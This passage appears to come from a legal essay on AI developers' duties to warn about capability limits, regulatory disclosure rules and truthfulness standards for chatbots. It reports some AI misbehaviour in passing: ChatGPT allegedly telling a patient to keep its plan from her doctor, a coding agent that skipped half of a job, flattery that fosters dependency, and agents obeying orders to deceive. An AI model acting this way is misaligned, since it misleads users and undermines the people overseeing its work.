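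An AI developer could easily make Special Electric's mistake. A large hospital knows that language models make errors, but it may not know that a particular model miscalculates doses for infants. After a patient was hurt, the developer could not simply assume that the hospital had told its doctors. The court suggested that a supplier of something extremely dangerous may need to ask how its buyer warns people. A developer that had asked a hospital this question and kept the answer would have a much stronger defence.

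Two of the judges thought even this rule was too lenient. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote that a supplier should either warn its buyer or know that the buyer is actually aware of the danger, because warning a direct customer is such a small burden. She also doubted that suppliers of raw materials still had no way to reach end users, given advances in information technology. Her doubt applies more strongly to a company that runs its product on its own servers than to one that ships asbestos in bags.

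### Products marketed straight to patients

The learned-intermediary rule is based on the assumption that patients rely on their doctors to choose a treatment. In 1991 Wyeth began using television and magazines such as *Glamour* to advertise Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted in the arm. Women who later sued said the advertisements praised Norplant's convenience and did not mention that removal could be painful and leave permanent scars.

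In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, Justice O'Hern (1999) held for the Supreme Court of New Jersey that a company that markets a drug directly to consumers can owe them a direct warning. Advertising to consumers had undercut three assumptions behind requiring drug makers to warn only doctors: that doctors decided which drugs patients took, that a maker's warning would disturb the doctor's relationship with the patient, and that makers could not reach patients anyway. Drug companies spent $1.3 billion on such advertising in 1998, and the advertisements encouraged patients to ask their doctors for products by name. O'Hern allowed that a fourth reason for the rule, the complexity of the subject, might survive.

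There were already exceptions for cases where the doctor did little. One covered mass vaccination clinics, where no doctor weighed the risks for each person. Massachusetts required direct warnings about contraceptive pills, partly because women often chose the pill themselves and saw a doctor about it only once a year. The Third Restatement requires a warning to the patient when the maker has reason to know that health-care providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

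Few courts have followed New Jersey on advertising. O'Hern acknowledged that the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, had recently applied the ordinary rule to Norplant itself. The Supreme Court of Texas also declined to make an exception for advertising on the facts of *Centocor v. Hamilton* in 2012. But a chatbot developer gains little from the decisions that reject *Perez*, because a doctor had to prescribe and insert Norplant whatever advertisements a woman had seen, while anyone can use ChatGPT without a prescription.

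### A hospital tool, a legal tool and a chatbot

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that reads patients' records and suggests drugs and doses. A bad suggestion could seriously harm a patient, but warning patients would achieve little because most of them never see the tool. The warning should go to the doctor, who can prevent that harm by checking the suggestion.

However, a developer that lists its model's weaknesses in an annex to the contract warns the hospital managers who sign it, not the doctors who use the tool. The developer could display the same information beside the suggested dose at almost no cost, and under *Feasel* that low cost counts against relying on the hospital to warn its doctors.

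It is less clear which version of the rule a court would use. The *Himes* version covers prescription drugs and many medical devices, but Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who writes for companies facing product claims, notes that software supporting a health professional's decisions may fall outside federal regulation of devices. The choice matters because under *Himes* the patient must show that the maker failed to warn her doctor, while under *Webb* the supplier must show that it was entitled to rely on the buyer.

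Lawyers are in some ways better placed than doctors to act as intermediaries. A lawyer who uses an AI research tool owes her client competent work, and she can look up any case it cites within minutes. The vendor may not need to warn her about invented cases, because they are already well known. But a tool might cite real cases without showing that later courts had overruled them. A lawyer who checked only that each case existed would miss this, and her general knowledge of AI errors would help her no more than Johns-Manville's general knowledge of asbestos helped Webb. The vendor should have to warn her about that specific weakness.

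The lawyer's client will probably have to sue her, not the vendor, because warning law seldom covers a lost lawsuit. She could then try to recover from the vendor under their contract. She therefore has her own financial reason to want an accurate account of the tool's limits.

With a consumer chatbot, there is usually no expert to warn. OpenAI's policy against seeking personalised medical advice without a licensed professional assumes that one is available. Bowen Wan had a doctor, but her parents allege that ChatGPT advised her to keep its plan from that doctor. If that is true, OpenAI could hardly claim it was relying on the doctor to warn her. It could also have warned Wan directly through the app. Under every factor in *Feasel*, OpenAI's duty is to warn ChatGPT's users themselves.

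The warning would need to do more than disclaim medical use. Lanphear discusses a newer product that reviews people's medical records and answers questions about their symptoms, though its maker states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". She expects plaintiffs to call this warning inadequate because the product's design encourages the use that the warning disclaims. That argument would have merit, because a user who has just uploaded her blood tests learns nothing from the disclaimer about which results the product tends to misread.

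Many deployers are not experts. A shop or fitness company that builds a chatbot on Meta's Llama 2 stands between Meta and the public, but it may know less about the model's failures than Meta does. It also has a reason to keep quiet about them. In *Webb*, the Supreme Court of California observed that a manufacturer might withhold a warning about an ingredient if the warning would make its product less attractive. Meta can't easily label the finished chatbot, just as a seller of bulk chemicals can't easily label every bottle that another company fills.

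It makes sense for the developer to warn the deployer in detail and for the deployer to warn its users about the product it has built. European law already requires some developers to give deployers documentation. A developer that runs the model on its own servers for the deployer can also require a suitable notice to users as a condition of access. A court applying *Webb* could reasonably ask a developer that had not done so why not.

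### An intermediary who recedes

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, at prices starting from $4.99 a month. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

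Patient number 50 has a learned intermediary in the full sense, because a doctor reviews her case before she gets the drug. Warning that doctor about the AI's weaknesses could protect her. Patient number 300 may already be using the cream by the time a doctor reviews her case, so a warning to the doctor could lead to a quick correction but can't prevent the first mistake. A doctor will probably never look at patient number 5,000's prescription.

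On the Restatement's test, then, Nolla should begin to warn patients directly once a doctor no longer approves each prescription. Nolla knows in advance when that will happen, so it can hardly claim to be surprised. It will also know more about its AI by then. If doctors found no serious error among 500 patients, with one prescription each, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or one patient in 167. Nolla could give patients that figure, and if the errors clustered in one skin condition, it could name the condition.

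The main terms of the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla deal with liability more fully than with warnings. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Patients keep any legal remedy that the agreement does not expressly waive, and Nolla may not imply that Utah endorses its technology. These terms give an injured patient someone to sue, but they do not require anyone to tell her beforehand what the AI gets wrong.

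Acne creams are a fairly safe place to try this, but Utah's earlier pilot covers more serious illnesses. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, an AI from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for diabetes and depression. Doctors review its decisions for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. A clinician originally chose each drug, but the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) still objected that in pilots like these human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made.

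The pilots also raise a question for drug companies, which have always relied on doctors to receive their warnings. *A New Intermediary* (2025), an article by the law firm Winston & Strawn, considers whether an AI that replaces the doctor could count as the learned intermediary. It suggests that drug makers might then have to supply warnings in a form that AI systems can process. But an AI can't be sued for failing to pass on a warning, as a doctor can, so courts should accept an AI in that role only if a company such as Nolla is legally responsible for it.

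### Whether the expert can judge the system

This approach works only if the expert knows enough to use the warning. Doctors study drugs for years, but few have studied how language models fail, and what a doctor learns about one version of a tool may not hold for the next. This is a serious problem under *Feasel*, which calls for an intermediary as knowledgeable as the supplier. Winston & Strawn add that neither doctors nor manufacturers can explain how AI systems reach their conclusions.

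People who favour warning professionals can answer that the less professionals know about AI, the more the developer has to tell them. Under *Himes*, the maker must disclose the significant risks that doctors do not generally know about. It needn't explain how the model works. The plaintiff in that case says Somatics should have disclosed the risk of permanent brain damage and amnesia, which a doctor can weigh without a theory of how ECT works. Similarly, a doctor who reads that a tool missed one in five dangerous combinations involving epilepsy drugs, but only one in fifty of the others, can check the epilepsy prescriptions herself without knowing anything about neural networks.

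The case for warning professionals is convincing when they have an independent way to check the system's output. It is weaker for a tool that predicts from hundreds of measurements which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who learns that one in five of its alarms about elderly patients is false still can't tell which ones. He can give these alarms less weight, but he may then ignore a true one.

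A fuller warning also helps only if the developer knows what to put in it and the expert reads it. On Somatics's account, Fidaleo read nothing the company sent. Experiments can show how often doctors and lawyers catch AI errors, which matters because once a developer has adequately warned the doctor, an injured patient can sue only the doctor. Developers would have a reason to send hospitals very long lists of possible failures, and Durrant recognised in the boat case that warnings become less effective when they are too broad. A court that accepted such a list as adequate would protect the developer and leave the doctor to pay for errors he had little chance of spotting, without helping the patient.

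## The case for public rules on disclosure and deception

A small business that loses a month because a coding agent skipped half of a job gets little help from product-warning law, and suing would probably cost more than the owner could recover. A public authority can act for all of the agent's customers at once, without waiting for an injury. It also usually doesn't have to prove what any one customer would have done with better information, which is often the hardest part of a private claim.

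Legislators can list what companies must disclose, or they can forbid companies to mislead people and leave regulators and courts to decide who has done so. Supporters of the second approach point out that laws against misleading people already exist. "No law has an AI exemption," writes the American privacy group EPIC in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

Supporters of prescribed disclosure answer that a company can obey a ban on misleading statements by saying very little, for example by not publishing an error rate. If the law required that figure and specified how to measure it, buyers could also compare products.

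### What the EU makes companies tell other companies

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to state capability limits accurately. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, assessing credit and triaging emergency patients, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider must supply instructions for use containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information". Among other things, the instructions must give:

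- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy it reached in testing, the metrics behind that figure, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, its performance for the particular groups of people it will be used on.

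Under Article 13, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to tell employers if it knew that the software did worse on scanned CVs. The law would require this targeted warning even if no applicant had ever complained. The employer must follow the company's instructions and tell applicants that it is using such a system, but it need not tell them what the system gets wrong. Article 13 therefore resembles the learned-intermediary rule, except that legislators decided in advance what the intermediary must be told.

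This duty does not apply to anyone yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. This is a persistent problem with prescribed disclosure, because a required accuracy figure is meaningless without an agreed way to measure accuracy.

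Article 13 covers only high-risk systems, though some press reports, such as The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, describe it as a rule for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. A chatbot does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it about their medication. Classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, and under the Act the provider's promotional materials help determine that purpose, as do its instructions. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosis would therefore support its case that the system is not high-risk, but advertisements inviting people to manage their health with ChatGPT would weaken that case.

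The rule for general-purpose models is Article 53, which has applied to new models since August 2025. Under it, a developer must give documentation to businesses that intend to build its model into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable them to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and must contain at least the items in Annex XII. These include:

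- the tasks the model is meant to perform;
- its acceptable use policy, licence and release date;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of its training data.

A developer could fill in every line of Annex XII without naming one thing the model does badly. The general clause about limitations would still apply, but an official can check whether a licence is missing much more easily than whether the documentation gives a good understanding of the model. Article 53 also lets developers protect trade secrets, and it exempts models released under free and open-source licences from the documentation requirements unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A shop that builds its customer chatbot on a free model may therefore receive no documentation, though it can download the model and test it.

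The shop's customers get even less information. Under Article 50, they must be told that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but the Act doesn't require anyone to tell them where the chatbot fails.

### New York's transparency reports

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires publication, unlike Article 53. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) summarises the Act for clients of the authors' law firm, Cooley. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time they deploy a model. They must give the state, but not the public, confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months,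 and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law forbids developers to make these submissions materially false or misleading.

Catastrophic risk means events such as mass deaths, so the officials who read the summaries would not be concerned with a model that confuses two antidepressants. The public report is unlikely to fill this gap. New York's amended law closely follows California's SB 53, under which a transparency report covers such matters as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The largest developers also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Neither law requires developers to list ordinary tasks that the model gets wrong. A system card no more specific about medical errors than GPT-4o's would probably satisfy New York's law.

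None of these rules would have changed what Scott Winters, the Florida pastor, saw under his chat with ChatGPT. The European rules cover disclosure to businesses, and New York's cover disclosure to the public, mainly about other kinds of danger. This is partly a choice about priorities, and legislators could extend the same rules to everyday errors. For now, a regulator who wants companies to give users better statements has to rely on laws against deception.

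### Italy and the line under the chat box

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened investigations into three chatbot companies: DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France and Scaleup of Turkey, which runs a service called NOVA AI. It suspected them of an unfair commercial practice because they had not told users clearly and immediately that their chatbots could produce false or invented content. The Next Web reports that the authority was most worried about health, finance and law, where relying on an answer might harm people.

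The companies were accused of omitting information, not of telling a particular lie. Under European consumer law, it is misleading in itself to omit information that an ordinary consumer needs to make a decision, so the duty not to mislead comes close to requiring companies to warn consumers.

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed all three cases on 30 April 2026 after accepting commitments from the companies, without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. Permanent notices in Italian below the chat windows now warn of hallucinations, and some link to further information. Before registering or paying, customers also see warnings that output may be unreliable and that they should check it. DeepSeek promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, and the authority accepted that current technology can't prevent them altogether. NOVA AI, which passes questions to other companies'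 chatbots, agreed to make clear that it provides a single interface and does not process the answers.

The commitments are enforceable. According to The Next Web, a company that failed to carry them out within 120 days risked a reopened case and a fine of up to about $11.6 million. The authority was also right about where to put the notice, since a user reading an answer about her tax return won't open the terms of service.

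Mistral agreed to a notice along the lines of "Le Chat may make mistakes. Please check responses", which is nearly the sentence that Winters had on his screen. The Italian case made a generic warning a legal minimum, where before it had been voluntary. This is better than no warning but still falls well short of a targeted one. Finding out whether a generic warning changes what users do requires experiments.

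NOVA AI's commitment may be the most useful of the three. A customer who knows that a given answer came from DeepSeek or ChatGPT can look up that model's known weaknesses, which she can't do if she believes she is using one company's own model.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

American regulators have had more success with companies that made precise claims. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts doctors' notes. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000, which are the same figure. At least four large Texas hospitals used its products. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, thought the figures were "likely inaccurate" and investigated Pieces under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The two sides settled in September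 2024.

A rate that low is very hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one summary in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces picked summaries at random, used a second AI to compare them with the medical records and flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and had a doctor review the flagged ones. The doctor would never have seen an error that the second AI missed. If that AI caught only half of the severe errors, the true rate would be double the measured one. A hospital also could not interpret either figure without knowing which errors Pieces counted as severe.

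The settlement deals with these problems sensibly. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, whenever Pieces uses a metric to market its generative AI, it must either state what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It may not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods. It must also tell customers about any "known, or reasonably knowable, limitations" of its products, including the risk that inaccurate output will cause physical or financial injury, and about misuses that make errors more likely.

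That last term goes well beyond the possibly misleading number in the advertisement that started the case. It requires Pieces to disclose capability limits, including those it hasn't found but reasonably could. The duty covers financial as well as physical injury, and it protects hospitals, though people usually think of consumer law as protecting shoppers. It binds only Pieces, for five years. If every AI vendor owed the same duty, the owner of the small business with the lazy coding agent would have something to rely on.

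Nobody established whether the advertised hallucination rate was accurate. Texas alleged only that the claims "may have violated" the statute, as the law firm Troutman (2024) noted. Pieces denied any violation in the settlement and told The HIPAA Journal that it believes it stated the rate accurately. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said does not mention the safety of its products or offer evidence of a risk to the public. Pieces paid no penalty, although the statute allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to The National Law Review. Quick settlements usually leave such questions unresolved, and although the hospitals gained a right to better information in future, they did not learn how often the software had been wrong.

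The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main national consumer-protection agency, did produce such a number in its 2025 case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, the tool had been built to classify academic writing, and on general text it was 53 per cent accurate, little better than chance. That figure would matter to a student or freelance writer whose work the tool wrongly flagged as AI-written. The FTC's order forbids Workado from making accuracy claims unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. Under an order like this, the regulator needn't prove that a figure is false, because a company that makes a claim without such evidence has already violated the order.

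### "Trustworthy and reliable"

OpenAI has not put a comparable number on ChatGPT's general accuracy, so its claims are harder to challenge. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it in their own state courts, mainly under consumer-protection statutes. They coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that it falsely presents ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", citing examples that include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

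The second charge concerns capability limits, and it is a small part of a very broad case. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* lists Arizona's five legal theories. Under one of them, deception by omission, Arizona accuses OpenAI of hiding how ChatGPT's humanlike manner and flattery foster dependency. Arizona raises inaccuracy under a different heading, arguing that it is unfair to offer medical, legal and accounting advice that is "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate".

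Whether a claim alleges deception or unfairness matters because the two call for different remedies. A company can cure a deception by telling the truth. Under the FTC's definition, which many state courts follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A targeted warning would also help OpenAI against an unfairness claim by making the injury easier to avoid, but it might not be enough if Arizona's objection is that ChatGPT gives medical advice at all.

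A ninth suit, which Florida filed in June 2026, shows how a state might prove the charge about reliability. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, prices a family's tamales and diagnoses mechanical faults. It also describes social media posts that encourage people to use ChatGPT to help manage their health, and it quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

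OpenAI can point out that the footer discloses this on the screen where people use the product. But under long-standing American consumer law, a seller that wins a customer's attention with a deceptive advertisement has already broken the law, even if it tells her the truth before she buys. Florida would still have to show that the advertisements were deceptive. Courts let sellers make vague boasts, known as puffery, on the theory that no sensible buyer relies on them. A picture of a successful tamale business is arguably puffery. A post that invites people to trust ChatGPT with their healthcare looks more like a factual claim, particularly if OpenAI had evidence of how often ChatGPT fails at that.

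Florida overstates the results of a study by public broadcasters, which it cites as showing that about 45 per cent of questions about world events put to AI chatbots produce errors. In the study, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem of any kind, many of them problems of sourcing, and about 20 per cent had major inaccuracies. The study dates from 2025, covered four assistants and dealt only with news. It would support a warning about news questions for the versions tested, but it can't show that ChatGPT is unreliable in general, and probably no single figure could.

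The stakes are much higher than in Italy. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in OpenAI's testing of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each misled user as a violation, the penalty for 100,000 users would be $1 billion. OpenAI's response was mainly about children. The company said it has built protections for young users into ChatGPT and wants policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

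Texas followed with its own suit on 23 October. Its petition makes the point about reliability more directly than Arizona's suit does, accusing OpenAI of promoting a product that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026). Among other things, Paxton wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. California's suit of November 2026 is about how OpenAI tested and contained its models, and has little to do with what users knew.

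The Texas case also illustrates a general worry about public enforcement, which is that an attorney general, unlike an injured person, can choose whom to sue for reasons other than who caused the injury. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Paxton was running for the US Senate with large donations from Elon Musk, whose company makes a rival chatbot, Grok, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk. These circumstances don't make the allegations false, and Arizona's attorney general, a Democrat, makes similar ones. But the worry is a reason for fixed disclosure rules, because they would apply to Grok and ChatGPT alike.

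### How far the state can make a company speak

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. Regulators who punish deception face little risk of a successful First Amendment challenge, because misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. Rules that require companies to disclose specific information are more vulnerable to such a challenge.

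The leading case favours disclosure. In 1982 an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The state disciplined him. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require advertisers to include such "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. The requirement had to be reasonably related to preventing deception, and not unjustified or so burdensome that it discouraged advertising.

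In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court found that a Californian law probably violated the First Amendment. The law required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The majority refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. The law also required unlicensed centres to state that they had no medical licence. This requirement failed too, even though it concerned a plain fact about the centres themselves, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and the notice could run to 29 words in as many as 13 languages, enough to overwhelm a short advertisement.

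An AI company challenging a disclosure law would rely on the second half of *NIFLA*. The state could point out that chatbots' medical errors are well documented and that a line beneath an answer doesn't drown it out. The majority also wrote that it was not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". A law requiring ChatGPT's footer would almost certainly survive, though one requiring a page of limitations with every answer might not.

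Targeted warnings are a harder problem because the facts may be in dispute. California once required sellers of the weedkiller glyphosate to warn that it was known to cause cancer. A World Health Organization agency had classed it as a probable carcinogen, but American regulators and others disagreed. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the state could not force sellers to take one side. An AI company could raise a similar objection to an official error rate. Pieces argued that its industry had no standard way of classifying the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries. If that is so, a state that picked one measure and made companies print the result would invite a legal challenge.

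The best reply is to have companies publish their own results. A rule could require a developer to disclose which tasks it tested, how it tested them and what it found, as Pieces must when it advertises a metric. The developer would be reporting what it did, and could add that it thinks the test is unfair. A rule that required it to rate its own product as dangerous would be harder to defend legally. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social network X against a California law that required platforms to report whether and how they defined hate speech and misinformation, partly because the law forced them to express opinions on contested subjects.

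An early ruling on AI disclosure supports the same conclusion. California requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing among other things that it compelled speech. Pao and colleagues report that in March 2026 the judge refused, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. The decision was preliminary, and xAI has appealed. But if information about training data helps consumers judge a model's reliability, a table of its errors should help them much more.

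### More statements to be sued over

Companies also object on practical grounds that a lawyer can later compare every fact they publish with their other statements. Pao and colleagues warn their clients of a "dual misrepresentation risk": a company may breach the disclosure statute, and its disclosures may then serve as evidence that it misled investors or customers elsewhere. They cite 16 shareholder class actions over AI in 2025, up from about seven in 2023.

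Their main example is Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It had to describe the incident to regulators, and the full story came out after California suspended its permit. Shareholders sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let their main claims proceed. The judge found that the difference between what Cruise told the public and what it told regulators was enough to support the allegation that it had knowingly misled shareholders.

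The judge rejected investors' claim over executives' description of Cruise's cars as "fully driverless", because investors would have taken the phrase to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. But the judge let their claim over "Level 4 autonomy", a term with a technical definition, go forward. From a defence lawyer's perspective, Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language, which is harder to measure against a standard.

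If AI companies take this advice, users will learn less. A chatbot maker would do better to call its product helpful than to publish that it misses one in five dangerous drug combinations. Similarly, Pieces attracted an investigation by publishing an error rate, while a competitor that only called its software accurate might have escaped notice. Laws against deception, used alone, can penalise companies for publishing the precise information that users need.

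That is a good argument for combining required disclosure with a ban on deception. If the law requires a company to publish an error rate, the company can't avoid risk by leaving it out, and the ban on deception gives it a reason to get the figure right. Cruise got into trouble because it told the public something different from what it had to tell regulators, and a company that tells both the same thing has much less to fear. Publishing a weakness also protects the company in one respect, because a customer can hardly complain that it hid a limit printed beside the answer.

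Honest mistakes are still a fair concern. A developer might publish a careful estimate and later find that users' questions are harder than its tests were. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A disclosure law for everyday errors could include the same defence, provided the developer corrects its estimate after discovering the error.

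## The case for holding a model's own statements to a standard of truth

A person who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together may read only the answer. A wrong answer that sounds sure misleads her about both the drugs and how far to trust the chatbot. Some scholars therefore think the law should deal with the answer itself, both what it states and how confidently. On this view, OpenAI's main duty to Scott Winters was to give him an accurate reply each time he asked ChatGPT whether it was certain.

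### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues define "careless speech" as text that answers a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of seven defects. It may contain an error, leave out vital context or rely on a single school of thought. It may give no sources, cite sources it isn't based on or summarise its sources wrongly. Or it may show no sign of uncertainty, even though the model had little data on the subject or answers the same question differently each time. This last defect matters most for capability limits, because readers can check a doubtful claim if they are told it is doubtful.

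The authors worry less about wild inventions than about small mistakes that only an expert would notice. The harm is often slow and spread across many people. For example, models sometimes repeatedly invent the same software package, and an attacker can then upload malicious code under that name.

Wachter and colleagues searched European law for a duty to tell the truth that might cover a model's statements. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly binds public bodies, and it protects incorrect statements as well as correct ones. The European Court of Human Rights has recognised no right against false content. Narrower duties require advertisers to describe goods accurately, scientists not to fabricate results and, in many countries, archives to keep accurate records. The AI Act does not require truthful output. The EU's product liability rules, then under revision, covered death, injury,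 damaged property and lost data. A separate directive on AI liability, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, would have required proof of a concrete harm.

Oddly, an advertiser who publishes false copy written by ChatGPT is responsible for it, while the company that built ChatGPT has no matching duty. The Italian cases suggest that this gap is a little narrower than the survey implies, since Italy applied consumer law to three chatbot companies. But it acted over the notices around the chatbots' answers, not the answers themselves.

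The authors' most promising precedent is German. When people typed the name of a food-supplement company's chairman into Google, autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology", with no basis in fact. Although the suggestions reflected other users' searches, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that they infringed his rights, because people expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name. This reasoning would weaken a chatbot maker's defence that everyone knows a model only predicts text. However, the court did not require Google to check suggestions in advance, only to act once someone told it of a violation and then prevent similar ones. The case also concerned reputation, so it may not extend to errors that defame nobody, such as a wrong dose.

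Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new duty to minimise careless speech, which would cover providers of both general and specialised models. Providers would have to align their models with reliable evidence and a range of sources, report on how they did so, and involve the public on contentious topics. A regulator could reasonably supervise this duty, but it would be a poor basis for a lawsuit over a particular answer. Almost every short answer leaves something out, and Wachter and colleagues accept that people can justifiably disagree about whether a given output is careless.

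### Negligent falsehoods

The year before ChatGPT's release, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a narrower test, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised were unacceptably likely to be false.

In one of their examples, an AI sales assistant claims that its company's hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. Evaluators would first decide whether the claim was likely to be false, using everything known by then. They would then ask what other AI sales assistants would have told the customer in the same position. If almost all of them would have been much more accurate or admitted not knowing, the claim was negligent.

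The standard compares a model with other systems because a company could otherwise excuse its falsehoods by deploying a weak model. American product law similarly holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. But if every chatbot overstates its medical knowledge, none of them looks negligent by comparison. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own systems for comparison, though they concede this might be expensive.

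A standard of truth can be applied without working out what the model believed. Many laws against lying require an intention to deceive, which is hard to prove for a chatbot. A rule that models state only what they believe would raise the same difficulty, and it could reward a company for training its model to believe convenient falsehoods.

People can tell most lies without breaking the law, but one reason to hold software to a stricter standard is scale. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI does it with superhuman speed or reach. Evans and colleagues add that a company with a lying chatbot has much less to fear than one that told hundreds of salespeople to lie, because any of those salespeople might talk to a journalist.

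They describe two kinds of institution to apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on complaints afterwards. A certifier would need a way to confirm that the company had deployed the model it submitted, and an adjudicator would need a record of the conversation. The developer would be responsible for a falsehood if it had built an unreliable system, and the deployer would be responsible if its instructions had caused the falsehood. Neither would be at fault if the system had reasonably relied on an outside source that turned out to be wrong.

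Evans and colleagues consider follow-up questions especially important. Every system will make some mistakes, but a user can uncover many of them if the system answers her follow-up questions honestly. An evaluator could test for this automatically by finding answers the system gets wrong, asking related questions, and checking whether it corrects itself or defends the error. A model that passed this test would have helped someone like Winters, who kept asking, more than a better footer would have.

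### Whether an AI could owe the duty itself

All of these duties fall on companies. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should themselves obey the law. They define agents as systems that do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that, under this proposal, the law would treat an agent as a "legal actor" with duties but no rights, without making it a legal person.

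The argument compares AI systems with human employees. An employee whose boss tells her to deceive a customer still has to obey the law, and she may refuse because she could be liable herself. AI systems that follow every instruction, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen", remove this check on the boss.

A direct duty might also help injured people sue. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems don't count as agents at common law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hands a start-up's market research, prototype and investor pitch to a team of AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. It would be difficult to hold him liable for what they do. If the agents owed duties, a court could find that one of them had committed a wrong and hold the founder liable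 for it.

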